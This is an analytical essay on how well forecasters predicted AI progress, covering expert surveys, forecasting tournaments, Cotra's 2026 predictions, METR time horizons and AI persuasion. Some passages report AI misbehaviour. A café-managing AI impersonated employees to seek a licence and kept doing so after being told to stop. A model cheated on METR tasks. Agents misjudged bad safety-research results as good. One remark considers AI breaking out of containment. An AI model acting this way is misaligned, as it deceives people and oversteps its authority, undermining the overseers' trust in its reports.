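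GPT-6.2 Astra is an unusually direct test of the paradox because it also does advanced intellectual work. Scott Aaronson (2026) reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that it produced the main ideas behind a new algorithm for finding the cheapest way to connect a network, a problem that had been open for decades. Yet it fails two in five simulated physical tasks, which a person capable of that work would be unlikely to do.

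This fits Moravec's observation but doesn't necessarily support his explanation. Developers trained the model mainly on text and code, so a lack of training on physical tasks could account for much of the gap. The higher success rate in the factory, where the models were built for robots, supports this, although the tasks there were different and probably narrower. The 2026 results don't settle whether the main obstacle is a lack of data or whether physical skill is inherently harder. If it is data, robots could catch up quickly once companies have collected enough, but otherwise they will take longer.

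Robots have become better at folding laundry, but none is known to have matched both the speed and the quality of an ordinary clothing store employee, which was the standard in the survey. In 2010 a robot at the University of California, Berkeley needed more than 20 minutes to fold one towel. By 2024 the startup Physical Intelligence had a robot that could unload a dryer and fold the clothes, though slowly.

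### Feasible does not mean first

Defenders of the surveys can reply that respondents were not asked to rank the tasks. In 2023 each person estimated dates for only four of the 39 tasks, and in 2016 each saw a random selection, so the ranking comes from combining different people's answers. A researcher who had seen laundry and the Putnam exam side by side might have thought harder about which machines would do first.

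The questions were also about feasibility. Grace and colleagues told respondents to call a task feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could choose to do it and succeed in less than a year. A task can be feasible long before anyone does it. Perhaps a rich laboratory could have built an excellent laundry folder by 2022 but had better uses for the money.

This is a fair defense of the forecasts for tasks that look overdue, but it makes the forecasts for tasks achieved early look worse. A task is feasible by the time somebody has done it, so the Putnam exam became feasible in 2025 at the latest, and the forecast was off by at least 25 years. The defense also doesn't work very well for laundry. Several companies have spent years on robots that fold clothes, which they would hardly have needed to do if the problem could be solved in one year.

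The wording of the questions is a more serious problem. The surveys asked for forecasts in two ways, and the gap between the answers was already visible in 2016 and large in 2023. In 2023, respondents who named a year for each probability gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance of arriving within 17 years, while those who gave a probability for each year put the same chance at 34 years. The surveys average the two kinds of answer for every task, so wording probably affects the forecast dates more than the order of the tasks.

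A different change of wording moved the answers even further. Some respondents were asked when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, and others were asked the same about every *occupation*. The two dates should be close together, since an occupation is roughly a bundle of tasks. In 2016 the answers were 2061 for tasks and 2138 for occupations, and in 2023 they were 2047 and 2116.

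Grace and colleagues can't explain the gap, but they suggest that people may have read the question about occupations as being about adoption, although it told them to "think feasibility, not adoption". Specialists make this mistake too. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND review whose first draft came largely from language models, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) describe the forecast for occupations as requiring economic deployment.

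This matters for the ten milestones because eight are tasks and two, retail sales and surgery, are occupations. If the word "occupation" pushes forecast dates back by decades, the survey's order partly reflects how its questions were worded. But leaving out both occupations lowers the rank correlation from 0.33 to 0.26, so mixing the two kinds of question did not cause the poor result. The remaining reversals all involve laundry or LEGO, except the one between Atari and Python.

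## AI forecasts of 2022 and 2026 scored by domain

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 had 172 questions, which covered climate technology, nuclear weapons and pandemics as well as AI. Its results can therefore show whether people who underestimate AI also underestimate other technologies. If so, they could correct much of the error by making all their predicted dates earlier. The surveys of machine-learning researchers can't show this because they only compared AI tasks with one another. The tournament's 169 participants were 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate forecasts in earlier tournaments.

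The organizers rewarded accurate forecasts and gave prizes for written arguments that improved other people's forecasts. Participants worked in teams for part of the time. According to Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, they made their last updates on October 31, 2022, a month before ChatGPT was released. By mid-2025 the answers to 38 questions were known, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* summarizes how the participants did.

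### Opposite errors in AI and climate technology

Both groups expected AI to improve more slowly than it did. The table gives the probabilities they assigned to four results that AI systems later achieved.

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (contest problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (multiple-choice exams in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
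| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The four results were far from independent, because better language models raised all four scores. If they had been independent, the superforecasters' forecasts would imply a chance of about one in 32,000 that all four would happen, and the experts' forecasts a chance of one in 500. If they were so closely linked that the least likely result guaranteed the rest, the chance would be 2.3% for the superforecasters and 8.6% for the experts. The superforecasters were badly surprised however closely the results were linked, but it was probably closer to one large surprise than to four.

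They also had some warning. In 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a statistician at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of MATH and MMLU scores. In *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), Steinhardt recalls that the first year's scores were in the far upper tail of those forecasts. He published that result in summer 2022, while the tournament was under way.

Hadshar lists the arguments teams gave for expecting advanced AI to take a long time. Larger models might stop getting better, developers might run out of training data, or the last part of the problem might be the hardest. Some participants pointed to the poor record of past AI forecasts and to a supposed optimistic bias in the AI predictions on Metaculus, a forecasting website. These arguments were about dates decades away, so they don't necessarily explain the low forecasts for 2024 and 2025. But applying the same discount for optimism to the benchmark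 questions would have made those forecasts worse.

In climate technology, participants made the opposite mistake and expected too much progress. Superforecasters' median forecast for the cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity in 2024 was $4.50 per kilogram, and the experts' was $3.50. The actual cost was $7.50. The forecasts for direct air capture, which uses machines to remove carbon dioxide from the atmosphere, were much further off. Superforecasters expected it to capture 320,000 tons in 2024 and experts expected 600,000, but the total was 10,000.

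No single correction for pace could have fixed both the superforecasters' 2022 AI forecasts and their carbon capture forecast. Predicting faster progress in every technology would have improved the AI forecasts but worsened the carbon capture forecast, which was already 32 times too high.

The experts in each field expected more from it than the superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate in AI and less accurate in climate technology. This may partly explain why the two groups were almost equally accurate overall. The most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, and the difference was not statistically significant. The AI comparison is also less reliable than the precise percentages make it seem, because few AI specialists took part. Only five answered one of the tournament's long-range AI questions, and nine answered another.

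### Test scores and revenue

The contrast between the AI and climate results may come from what was measured rather than from the field. The four AI results are test scores or something close to them, which a laboratory can raise by training one better model. The two climate results are a price and a quantity, which change only when companies build a lot of equipment. Perhaps forecasters in any field are too pessimistic about what the best system can do and too optimistic about industry.

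An earlier Metaculus tournament about AI, which offered prize money, provides some support for this. An analyst at Open Philanthropy found that participants had underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power, publication-based measures and, to a lesser extent, economic measures.

Forecasts for 2025 went wrong in a different way. In a survey by the AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, 421 people predicted where various measures would stand at the end of that year. The figures below come from Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*.

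| Measure | At the time of the survey | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning engineering, 1 = strong human solution) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
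| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the top national problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

This time the benchmark forecasts were fairly good, apart from Cybench, and the revenue forecast was too low by almost half. Part of the revenue error came from the survey, which gave an outdated starting figure. Epoch AI puts the true figure at the end of 2024 at about $6.4 billion. Even tripling that would give only $19.2 billion, and tripling was at the high end of the growth many respondents expected.

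Respondents also misjudged some risks more than others. At the time, OpenAI rated its models' dangers as low, medium, high or critical. Its rating for cybersecurity rose from low to medium, which the median respondent had given a 60% chance. Its rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons rose from medium to high, which the median respondent had given only a 30% chance.

A forecaster who had learned from the earlier tournaments to expect high test scores and slow commercial growth would therefore have been wrong about revenue in 2025. The comparison is imperfect because the earlier tournaments had different forecasters. AI Digest recruited its forecasters mostly through its newsletter and social media, and half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Given that expectation, it is unsurprising that they did not underestimate benchmarks by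 much, but more surprising that they were too cautious about revenue.

### Why simple trends beat most forecasters

If errors can go either way, a forecaster might do better to extend each measure's own trend. The Forecasting Research Institute tested this on the 2022 tournament by comparing participants with two simple algorithms, one that assumed nothing would change and one that continued the current trend. Individual superforecasters and experts did not beat either algorithm.

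The participants forecast more accurately than a sample of educated members of the public, which scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. That would put a typical member of the public at about the third percentile of participants. The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts. There was weak evidence that this combined forecast beat the assumption of no change, but it did not beat the trend.

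However, the Forecasting Research Institute cautions that the algorithms did well partly because of the choice of questions. Many were about unlikely events that did not happen, or quantities that change slowly. If an event doesn't happen, an algorithm that rules it out gets a perfect score, and a careful forecaster who gave it a 3% chance does slightly worse. The algorithm would score much worse than the forecaster if the event did occur, but over three years most such events don't. Carbon capture is an example of a quantity that changes slowly. The world's direct air capture plants were already removing roughly 0.01 million tons a year in 2022, so assuming no change would have been almost exactly right.

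On the AI benchmarks, a forecast of no change would have been very inaccurate. Extending the trend is more promising, and there is one piece of evidence for it from the 2025 survey. Epoch AI read a few dozen respondents' explanations and thinks the Cybench forecasts were too low partly because people said the test was hard instead of extending its existing trend.

But forecasters have no trend to extrapolate on a new benchmark. FrontierMath was less than two months old when OpenAI announced that its o3 model had raised the best score from about 2% to about 24%. Extrapolating from the earlier results would have predicted almost no improvement. Respondents who answered the survey after the announcement could start from 24% instead of 2%, so the median forecast of 40% is less impressive than it looks.

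So far, the tournament provides little evidence that people who forecast well over a few years are better guides to the long term. The correlations between participants' accuracy on the 38 questions and their views on the risk of catastrophe by 2100 were all close to zero, so neither the optimists nor the pessimists were notably more accurate in the short term.

### Cotra's ten predictions for 2026

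Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, which measures what AI systems can do, came third among the 421 people in the 2025 survey. She still overestimated nearly every benchmark and expected revenue of about $17 billion. In January 2026 she published predictions for the year on her blog, Planned Obsolescence (2026). By early March, she thought her forecast of how long a software task AI could complete was much too conservative.

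Ten of the predictions describe tasks instead of numbers, two in each of five fields. Cotra thought AI had about an 80% chance of being able to do the easier task in each field by December 31, and about a 20% chance of being able to do the harder one. She scored them on August 13 with help from two AI models, Fable and Sol. Cotra calls a task "falsified" once AI has done it. The table says "done" instead, because "falsified" is confusing for the easier tasks, which she had predicted AI would do. A dash means nothing has clearly changed the August verdict.

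| Field | Task | Forecast | August 2026 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem of the 2026 Olympiad | 80% | done | – |
| Mathematics | Write a paper fit for a top journal or conference | 20% | ambiguous, but done "in spirit" | mathematics clearly good enough |
| Game play | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old | 80% | done | – |
| Game play | Match a top player's win rate at *Slay the Spire 2* | 20% | not done | much closer |
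| Game design | Make a passable two-hour visual novel | 80% | probably done | – |
| Game design | Make an excellent text adventure or visual novel | 20% | not done | – |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute story | 80% | not done, but close | – |
| Video | Make a film of over ten minutes at festival standard | 20% | not done | – |
| Logistics | Organize a child's birthday party for about 20 | 80% | unclear | – |
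| Logistics | Organize a wedding for 100 | 20% | far from done | – |

AI exceeded the forecast most in mathematics. In 2025 AI systems won Olympiad gold without solving the sixth and hardest problem, and in July 2026 several got full marks. In the two months or so before Cotra's review, AI agents settled more than a dozen open questions, and proof-checking software confirmed the results. When she announced on social media that the harder prediction had been met too, several people replied that AI could not explain its work well enough to write the paper. Cotra agreed that this made the verdict ambiguous, and thought AI's poor writing might keep the prediction from being met by the end of the year. But she had mostly been thinking of the mathematics, and the later results on matrix multiplication and the four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture clearly meet that part.

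In games, Claude Opus 4.7 finished *Pokémon Red* in May after months of play and about 112,000 steps. Fable finished *Pokémon FireRed* in June in about 50 hours, which Cotra thinks is close to the time a ten-year-old would need. She adds that a child's brain does far more computation than the model, so the model seems to learn the game more efficiently by that measure.

In August, AI still could not play *Slay the Spire 2*, a card game with adjustable difficulty, at a high level. Even with software built specially for the game, one project had won six of ten games at the lowest difficulty and none of 21 two levels up. Later in the year, *How well can AI play Slay the Spire?* (Chen, 2026) reported that frontier models were winning more than 90% of games at the easiest setting and up to 20% at the hardest. Whether this matches a top player depends on how much practice the player has had. Cotra's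 January prediction did not specify an amount, but by August she had set it at 50 hours. She had also ruled out special training and guides to the game, so a high win rate alone would not show whether the prediction had come true.

Cotra included games mainly because they show whether an AI system can learn through practice. Ou's *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* found that Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Fable 5.2 were the first models to improve substantially over ten attempts at a board game. This makes the harder game-play task look more achievable than it did in August, though the result comes from a different game.

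Results for video and logistics were closer to the forecast. Several startups offered to make short films from a prompt, but when Cotra asked the models for the best examples, they returned only simpler scenes, such as fish swimming. She still expected the four-minute film by the end of the year. Fable's answer on the birthday party was that AI had probably organized one without anybody documenting it, while Sol's was that it probably had not. Cotra leaned toward Sol's answer. She suspected that agents might be able to do it if somebody spent more on setting them up than a child's party is worth. She was more confident that AI had not organized a wedding, because companies would have a good reason to offer the service and she was sure she would have heard of it.

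### Were the milestones really early?

Cotra's overall impression was that AI was reaching the milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. A rough count gives a similar figure. Her probabilities add up to five milestones reached by the end of the year, four easier and one harder. August 13 was 60% of the way from the predictions to the deadline, so at a steady pace AI should have reached three by then. It had reached four, a third more than expected, if the visual novel and the mathematics paper are counted.

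Without those two tasks, the count falls to two successes, a third fewer than expected. The verdict on the visual novel is especially uncertain because Fable and Sol based it on games that their sellers advertised as made almost entirely by AI. Cotra suspected that most of these games took more human work than her prediction allowed, though she thought a good general-purpose agent could probably manage the task. The expected number also rests on the crude assumption that successes arrive at a steady pace. Models improve during the year, so more of the successes should come late.

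If nothing else arrives before December 31, the generous count will still be four, one below the forecast for the whole year. Milestones can therefore come early without the year's total exceeding the forecast. Cotra's probabilities also allowed for one harder task to succeed, so the mathematics paper doesn't by itself show that she was badly calibrated. Ten predictions are too few to test calibration anyway, and the two video tasks are almost the same task. Cotra later decided that she had set them too close together, because much of the difficulty of making a ten-minute film may lie in making four coherent minutes.

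Cotra also warns that she chose the ten tasks partly because they are easy to specify, which tends to make them easier for AI. Real jobs often involve working out what the client wants, so a forecast based on these tasks might be too early for those jobs. Partly for this reason, she did not automatically raise her probabilities for more extreme events, such as AI taking over nearly all AI research.

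The ten predictions have no individual dates, but their probabilities imply that the easier tasks should generally come first. There were two exceptions in the August verdicts. AI produced mathematics worthy of a top journal before anyone had shown that it could organize a birthday party or make a coherent four-minute film. These exceptions could easily be due to chance on such a short list, but they are more significant because mathematics also came much earlier than researchers in the 2016 survey and participants in the 2022 tournament expected.

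Cotra blames weak reliability and judgment for AI's difficulty with organizing weddings. Moravec's paradox doesn't explain the difficulty, because an assistant can organize a party or a wedding almost entirely by email, telephone and online payment. But the work involves weeks of messages to people who may change their minds, and a mistake with the caterer may not be noticed until the day itself. In mathematics, by contrast, a proof checker can reject a faulty argument as soon as it is written.

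## How long AI systems can work alone

A wedding planner runs a project for months with little supervision, and an AI system would need the same autonomy to replace one. The best-known measure of autonomy is METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI system can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a person. METR's tasks mostly involve software, so a long time horizon is weak evidence that an AI system could plan a wedding.

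### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

1. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity to do each task as quickly as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. Where it has no reliable times, it uses estimates.
2. An AI agent attempts each task six times.
3. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon is where it crosses 80%.

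The curve has two parameters for each AI system:

*P*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

Here *t* is the human time, *h* is the 50% horizon, and *β* measures how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. Solving for *t* gives the formula that METR (2026) uses for the horizon at any success rate *p*:

horizon = *h* · (1/*p* − 1)^(1/*β*)

At 80%, the term in brackets is 1/4, so a system with a 50% horizon of ten hours has an 80% horizon of 2.5 hours if *β* is 1, but about 38 minutes if *β* is 0.5. Two systems with the same 50% horizon can therefore differ fourfold in how long a job they can do fairly reliably.

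A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, which agents usually finish several times faster. The agent succeeds about half the time across tasks of that length, but its chance of success on individual tasks can vary widely. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at around a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Repeated attempts help only on tasks with mixed results.

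METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) put the 50% horizon of OpenAI's o3 at around 110 minutes. The longest horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, perhaps faster since 2024. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updated METR's results using much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. At that pace, the horizon grows about tenfold in a year, compared with a little over threefold at a seven-month doubling time.

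### Forecasts for the end of 2026

In January 2026 Cotra expected the longest 50% horizon to reach 24 hours by the end of the year. The best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about five hours. Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026) explains that the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours, which Cotra raised in case progress had sped up. METR then estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after Opus 4.5. By early March Cotra's guess for the end of the year was more than 100 hours.

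The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a regular survey of AI experts, superforecasters and the public, covered the 80% horizon instead. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the results of its eighth wave, which ran from April 20 to May 11.

| Forecaster | Made in | Success rate | Forecast for end of 2026 | Reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
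| Cotra | January | 50% | 24 hours (likely range 15–40) | about 40 hours by November |
| Cotra | March | 50% | over 100 hours | about 40 hours by November |
| Panel, experts | April–May | 80% | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by May 8 |
| Panel, superforecasters | April–May | 80% | 3.5 hours | 3.1 hours by May 8 |
| Panel, public | April–May | 80% | 3 hours | 3.1 hours by May 8 |

The table lists 40 hours on the assumption that "about a work week" refers to the 50% horizon. If so, Cotra's January forecast was too low and her March correction was probably too high. Both misses are small in calendar time. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, models would have passed 24 hours around the beginning of September, four months early, and would reach 100 hours in about April 2027, three to four months late. These dates are rough, partly because METR changed its tasks in between.

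The panel's forecasts were less accurate. Anthropic's Mythos Preview had nearly reached the experts' year-end figure before the survey closed. Even at the old seven-month doubling time, the 80% horizon would have passed the experts' and superforecasters' medians by mid-June, more than six months early. The experts' median date for a model first completing eight-hour tasks at 80% success was 2030, and the superforecasters' was 2028. Extrapolating from Mythos Preview gives a date between October 2026 and February 2027, depending on the doubling time.

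The panel's starting figure was 1.5 hours. The median expert's forecast of 3.4 hours by the end of December implies a doubling time of about seven months, which matches METR's long-run trend almost exactly. Cotra had also started from that trend in January. Extending a trend was sensible, but the recent trend was steeper, and the panel's starting figure was about to go out of date, much like the revenue figure in the AI Digest survey.

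### A longer horizon in one field than in another

If a number keeps rising, a forecast of it can be wrong about little except timing. But a forecaster could predict exactly when AI will reach a week-long time horizon and still be wrong about which week-long jobs it can do.

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimated time horizons for work other than software, including self-driving and computer use, from data that was often less reliable than the software data. The horizons followed similar exponential trends but at different levels. METR expects horizons to range over several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks.

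Differences that large can mean that AI systems reach the same horizon years later in one field than in another. Suppose the horizons in two fields both double every four months, but the second is 100 times shorter than the first. AI systems would then be able to work alone for a week in the second field about 27 months after they could in the first. The second field could still overtake the first if its horizon grew faster, so an order based on today's horizons is reliable only if the assumed growth rates are right.

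Even within software, a forecaster can underestimate how much longer AI systems can work on some kinds of task than on others. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, had expected the 50% horizon to be about four times as long on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check and need few new ideas as on METR's tasks. In Redwood's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), he puts the ratio at around 20 and thinks that well over 100 is plausible. He estimated that the horizon on these easily checked tasks was between one month and several years in March 2026.

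Greenblatt gave AI agents two software projects that he thought would take a person 3 to 30 years. He spent an hour or two writing instructions, and the agents completed what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work on each, with occasional reminders. In one project, the agents' program came close to a commercial one, or beat it, in some respects, but it had bugs, missing features and poor code.

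They managed this mainly because they could test their own work. An agent writes a set of tests, runs its program against them, fixes what fails and repeats this many times. A bad early decision usually delays the project but doesn't ruin it. Developers can also use automatic checks to train models on such tasks. However, the agents are much less reliable than their long 50% horizon suggests. Greenblatt thinks their 90% horizon is closer to hours or days.

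This looks more like an error of direction than Cotra's did, because Greenblatt misjudged the gap between two kinds of software task as well as the overall pace. But most of the evidence comes from one researcher's trials and a few public demonstrations, including a C compiler written almost entirely by Claude. People tend to publicize projects that went well.

### Running a business or an event

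AI now does very well on office tasks with clear instructions. OpenAI's GDPval test covers such tasks in 44 professions, and graders prefer a human professional's answer to Claude Fable 5's less than 5% of the time, although the graders are also AI systems. Results are much weaker when the job is to keep something running. *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (Wiblin, 2026) collects several of these weaker results, current to early July.

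| Test | Work | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Vending-Bench 2 | Run a simulated vending machine business, starting with $500 | about $10,000, compared with over $60,000 expected from a good human player |
| AI Village | Carry out real projects, such as fundraising and live events | $2,000 raised for charity, and an event in a park that 23 people attended |
| Andon Labs café, Stockholm | Manage a café with two baristas | bank balance down from $18,000 to $2,000 in two months |
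| Andon Labs shop, San Francisco | Manage a shop | bank balance down from $94,000 to $64,000 in about three months |
| AA-Briefcase | Do a month of office work, using thousands of messy files | the best model completed everything in about 3% of tasks |

Mona, the café's AI manager, arranged electricity and broadband and applied for permission to put tables outside. It also invented the floor plan for that application, ordered 120 eggs although the café could not cook them, and impersonated an employee of Andon Labs to apply for an alcohol license. When people told it to stop, it tried again under another employee's name.

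The losses alone don't show that a person would have done better. Most new cafés fail, rent in San Francisco is very high, and nobody ran a matching shop with a human manager. The only human benchmark for the simulated vending machine is the designers' estimate of what a good player could earn. Wiblin also notes that some recent models scored lower because their developers had trained them to avoid the cutthroat tactics that win the game.

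In the San Francisco shop, the AI manager handled daily operations reasonably well but did almost no long-term planning. The vending machine models similarly failed to work out how to make the most money. "Make a profit" is a poorly specified goal because the manager has to decide which problems matter, and it may not be clear for months whether those decisions were good. A large event, such as the wedding in Cotra's predictions, is difficult for the same reasons, and nobody can rerun it.

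METR has started to test judgment directly. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, METR had models design new tests for AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

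The AI systems' earnings in the vending machine simulation also rose about tenfold in a year. This doesn't show that they are catching up on messy work, because a tenfold rise in simulated profit isn't comparable to a tenfold rise in task length. Wiblin considers the lack of a common measure one of the most important gaps in forecasting AI, because without such a measure nobody can tell whether the difference between clean and messy work is shrinking.

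### Ordinary work inside OpenAI

OpenAI came closer to a common measure by grouping its employees' research tasks by how long a person would need and estimating how often coding agents finished them without human intervention. EconoTimes reported the estimates in *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

| Human time needed | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
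| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

METR's formula converts these percentages into rough time horizons, assuming typical task lengths of three and six hours. The 50% horizon rises from a little under an hour in March to about 2.4 hours in October, doubling about every five months. This is nearly as fast as the growth on METR's tasks, but it starts from a much lower level. The 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to about 17. These estimates are imprecise because they rest on four percentages, and the 80% figures extrapolate to tasks much shorter than any in the table.

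Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, reaches a similar result and concludes that charts like METR's badly mislead people about what AI can do. His ratios imply an 80% horizon of about 12 minutes on OpenAI's internal work and 9 minutes on Google's. For the best models in September, he gives a horizon of 26.7 hours on METR's scale, more than 100 times longer. However, he converted that figure from an index of scores on many benchmarks, and METR never measured it directly. When he uses the same models for both figures, the gap falls to 33 times for OpenAI and 41 times for Google.

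The 80% comparison may also understate the agents' abilities. If one in four tasks were impossible, for example because the employee left out essential information, no agent could reach 80% at any task length. Employees may also have started delegating harder work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) found that agents were handling increasingly complex tasks.

Even so, the gap is probably real and larger than people expected. In the spring, Greenblatt thought horizons on random internal tasks at AI companies were two or three times shorter than on METR's tasks. Comparing 2.4 hours with a 40-hour work week gives a factor of about 17, though the models and the scoring may differ. Success also depended more on the kind of task than on its length. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to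 run finished models for users.

### How much depends on the choice of tasks

METR's tasks are self-contained, have clear instructions and mostly allow automatic scoring. METR says that most jobs are messier, and that agents perform substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole than when automatic tests score it. The people whose times serve as the human baseline also lacked the background knowledge an employee would have. Wiblin suggests that somebody who knew the software well might need only a tenth of the time for some tasks, which would make the AI look much less impressive.

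The fitted curve can also distort the results when there are few tasks at a given length. *How to game the METR plot* objects to drawing large conclusions from only 14 samples. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded almost 60% of the time on tasks of one to two hours, but its estimated horizon was only 59 minutes because it failed every task between two and four hours, which lowered the whole curve.

A tenfold increase in the horizon doesn't always represent the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans need. Tasks that take humans 2 minutes and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

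The doubling time seems more robust than the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the estimates of how long tasks take people, including failed attempts. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error as large as the normal variation between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The check used METR's tasks, so it can't show whether the trend would hold for a different set of tasks.

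METR is most cautious about its longest measurements. In January, METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 long tasks. By May, it warned that horizons above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6's horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cheating made GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon hard to measure. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives it as about 11 hours if attempts with cheating count as failures, 71 hours if METR excludes them, and over 270 hours if they count as successes. METR considered none of these figures robust.

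METR's newer and longer tasks should reduce the shortage, but Cotra raises a problem they don't solve. A one-hour debugging job is hard to divide, whereas a year-long project is usually a collection of shorter jobs that several people can do at once. If agents can reliably do 80-hour tasks, a team of them might handle much larger projects by dividing the work and keeping good records. Cotra doubts that this will fully work, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might take two months. But if it works even fairly well, the measured horizon could rise sharply without a matching increase in what any single agent can do.

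### Does autonomy have a place in the order?

"Autonomy" is too broad to have one place in an order of capabilities, because the order can be right for one kind of work and wrong for another. Greenblatt estimates that agents could do months of easily checked programming by March 2026. A few months later, an AI manager could keep a café open but could not stop it from losing money.

The different kinds of autonomy are still related. Horizons have grown at similar rates in several fields, and newer models have mostly improved at clean and messy work together. A forecaster can therefore treat autonomy as a general trend with a different delay for each field, as long as the forecast names the work, its length and the required success rate. For example, a forecaster could estimate when AI will have "a 50% chance of completing a 40-hour programming task with automatic tests", whereas "able to work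 alone for a week" is too vague to date because it could refer to either programming or managing a café.

For alignment, delays in particular skills could matter more than the general trend. Greenblatt found agents quite good at hacking without help, where it is usually clear at once whether an attack has worked. When he had agents run small safety research projects, the biggest obstacle was poor judgment, including treating bad results as good ones. Systems may therefore become autonomous enough to break out of containment before they are autonomous enough to do trustworthy safety research. That order would be a problem for Langosco's plan, which relies on getting useful research from a system that people can still contain.

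## Whether AI persuasion arrived early

Persuading somebody takes much less autonomy than running a café, since a conversation can be over in ten minutes. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who later led the AI 2027 scenario, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, both thought AI might become very persuasive before it became very capable in general. Whether they were right depends on what counts as persuasion. Researchers can measure how much one conversation changes opinions, or whether AI changes them more than skilled people do. It is much harder to get data on a third measure, AI's influence on the public outside experiments.

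### What the forecasters committed to

In *Persuasion Tools*, Kokotajlo (2020) expected progress to be "gradual and slow", with defenses improving too. He thought public reasoning would get worse, but not massively. He also gave reasons why persuasion tools might improve faster than the defenses before other kinds of transformative AI arrived. Weak versions, such as recommendation algorithms, already existed. A persuasive system would not need general intelligence, and it could learn from millions of conversations, which no human propagandist can do. But the essay gave no dates, and a forecast of gradual change is hard to prove wrong.

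Kokotajlo's next attempt was much more specific. In August 2021 he published *What 2026 looks like*, a year-by-year story that he offered as his best guess, though he expected reality to diverge from it quickly. In the story, governments and political campaigns are training large models to produce propaganda by 2024, and some of these models use polls to learn which content changes people's opinions. By 2026 the Internet has split into four territories with different propaganda and censorship, and most people adopt the opinions promoted in theirs. AI assistants become useful for serious economic tasks only in 2026, about two years after mass persuasion begins.

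It also predicts that AI will match human experts at Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation and betrayal, in 2025. Meta's Cicero played it well in 2022, a signed error of about −3 years. Kokotajlo has since qualified this success, noting that Cicero did as well as people only when its opponents didn't know they were playing a machine.

In a one-sentence post on October 25, 2023, Altman said he expected AI to become superhuman at persuasion "well before" it became superhuman at general intelligence. The University of Birmingham's *Super-persuasive AI* reproduces the post. He gave an order but no date, and he did not define "superhuman" for either ability.

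### How far one conversation moves people

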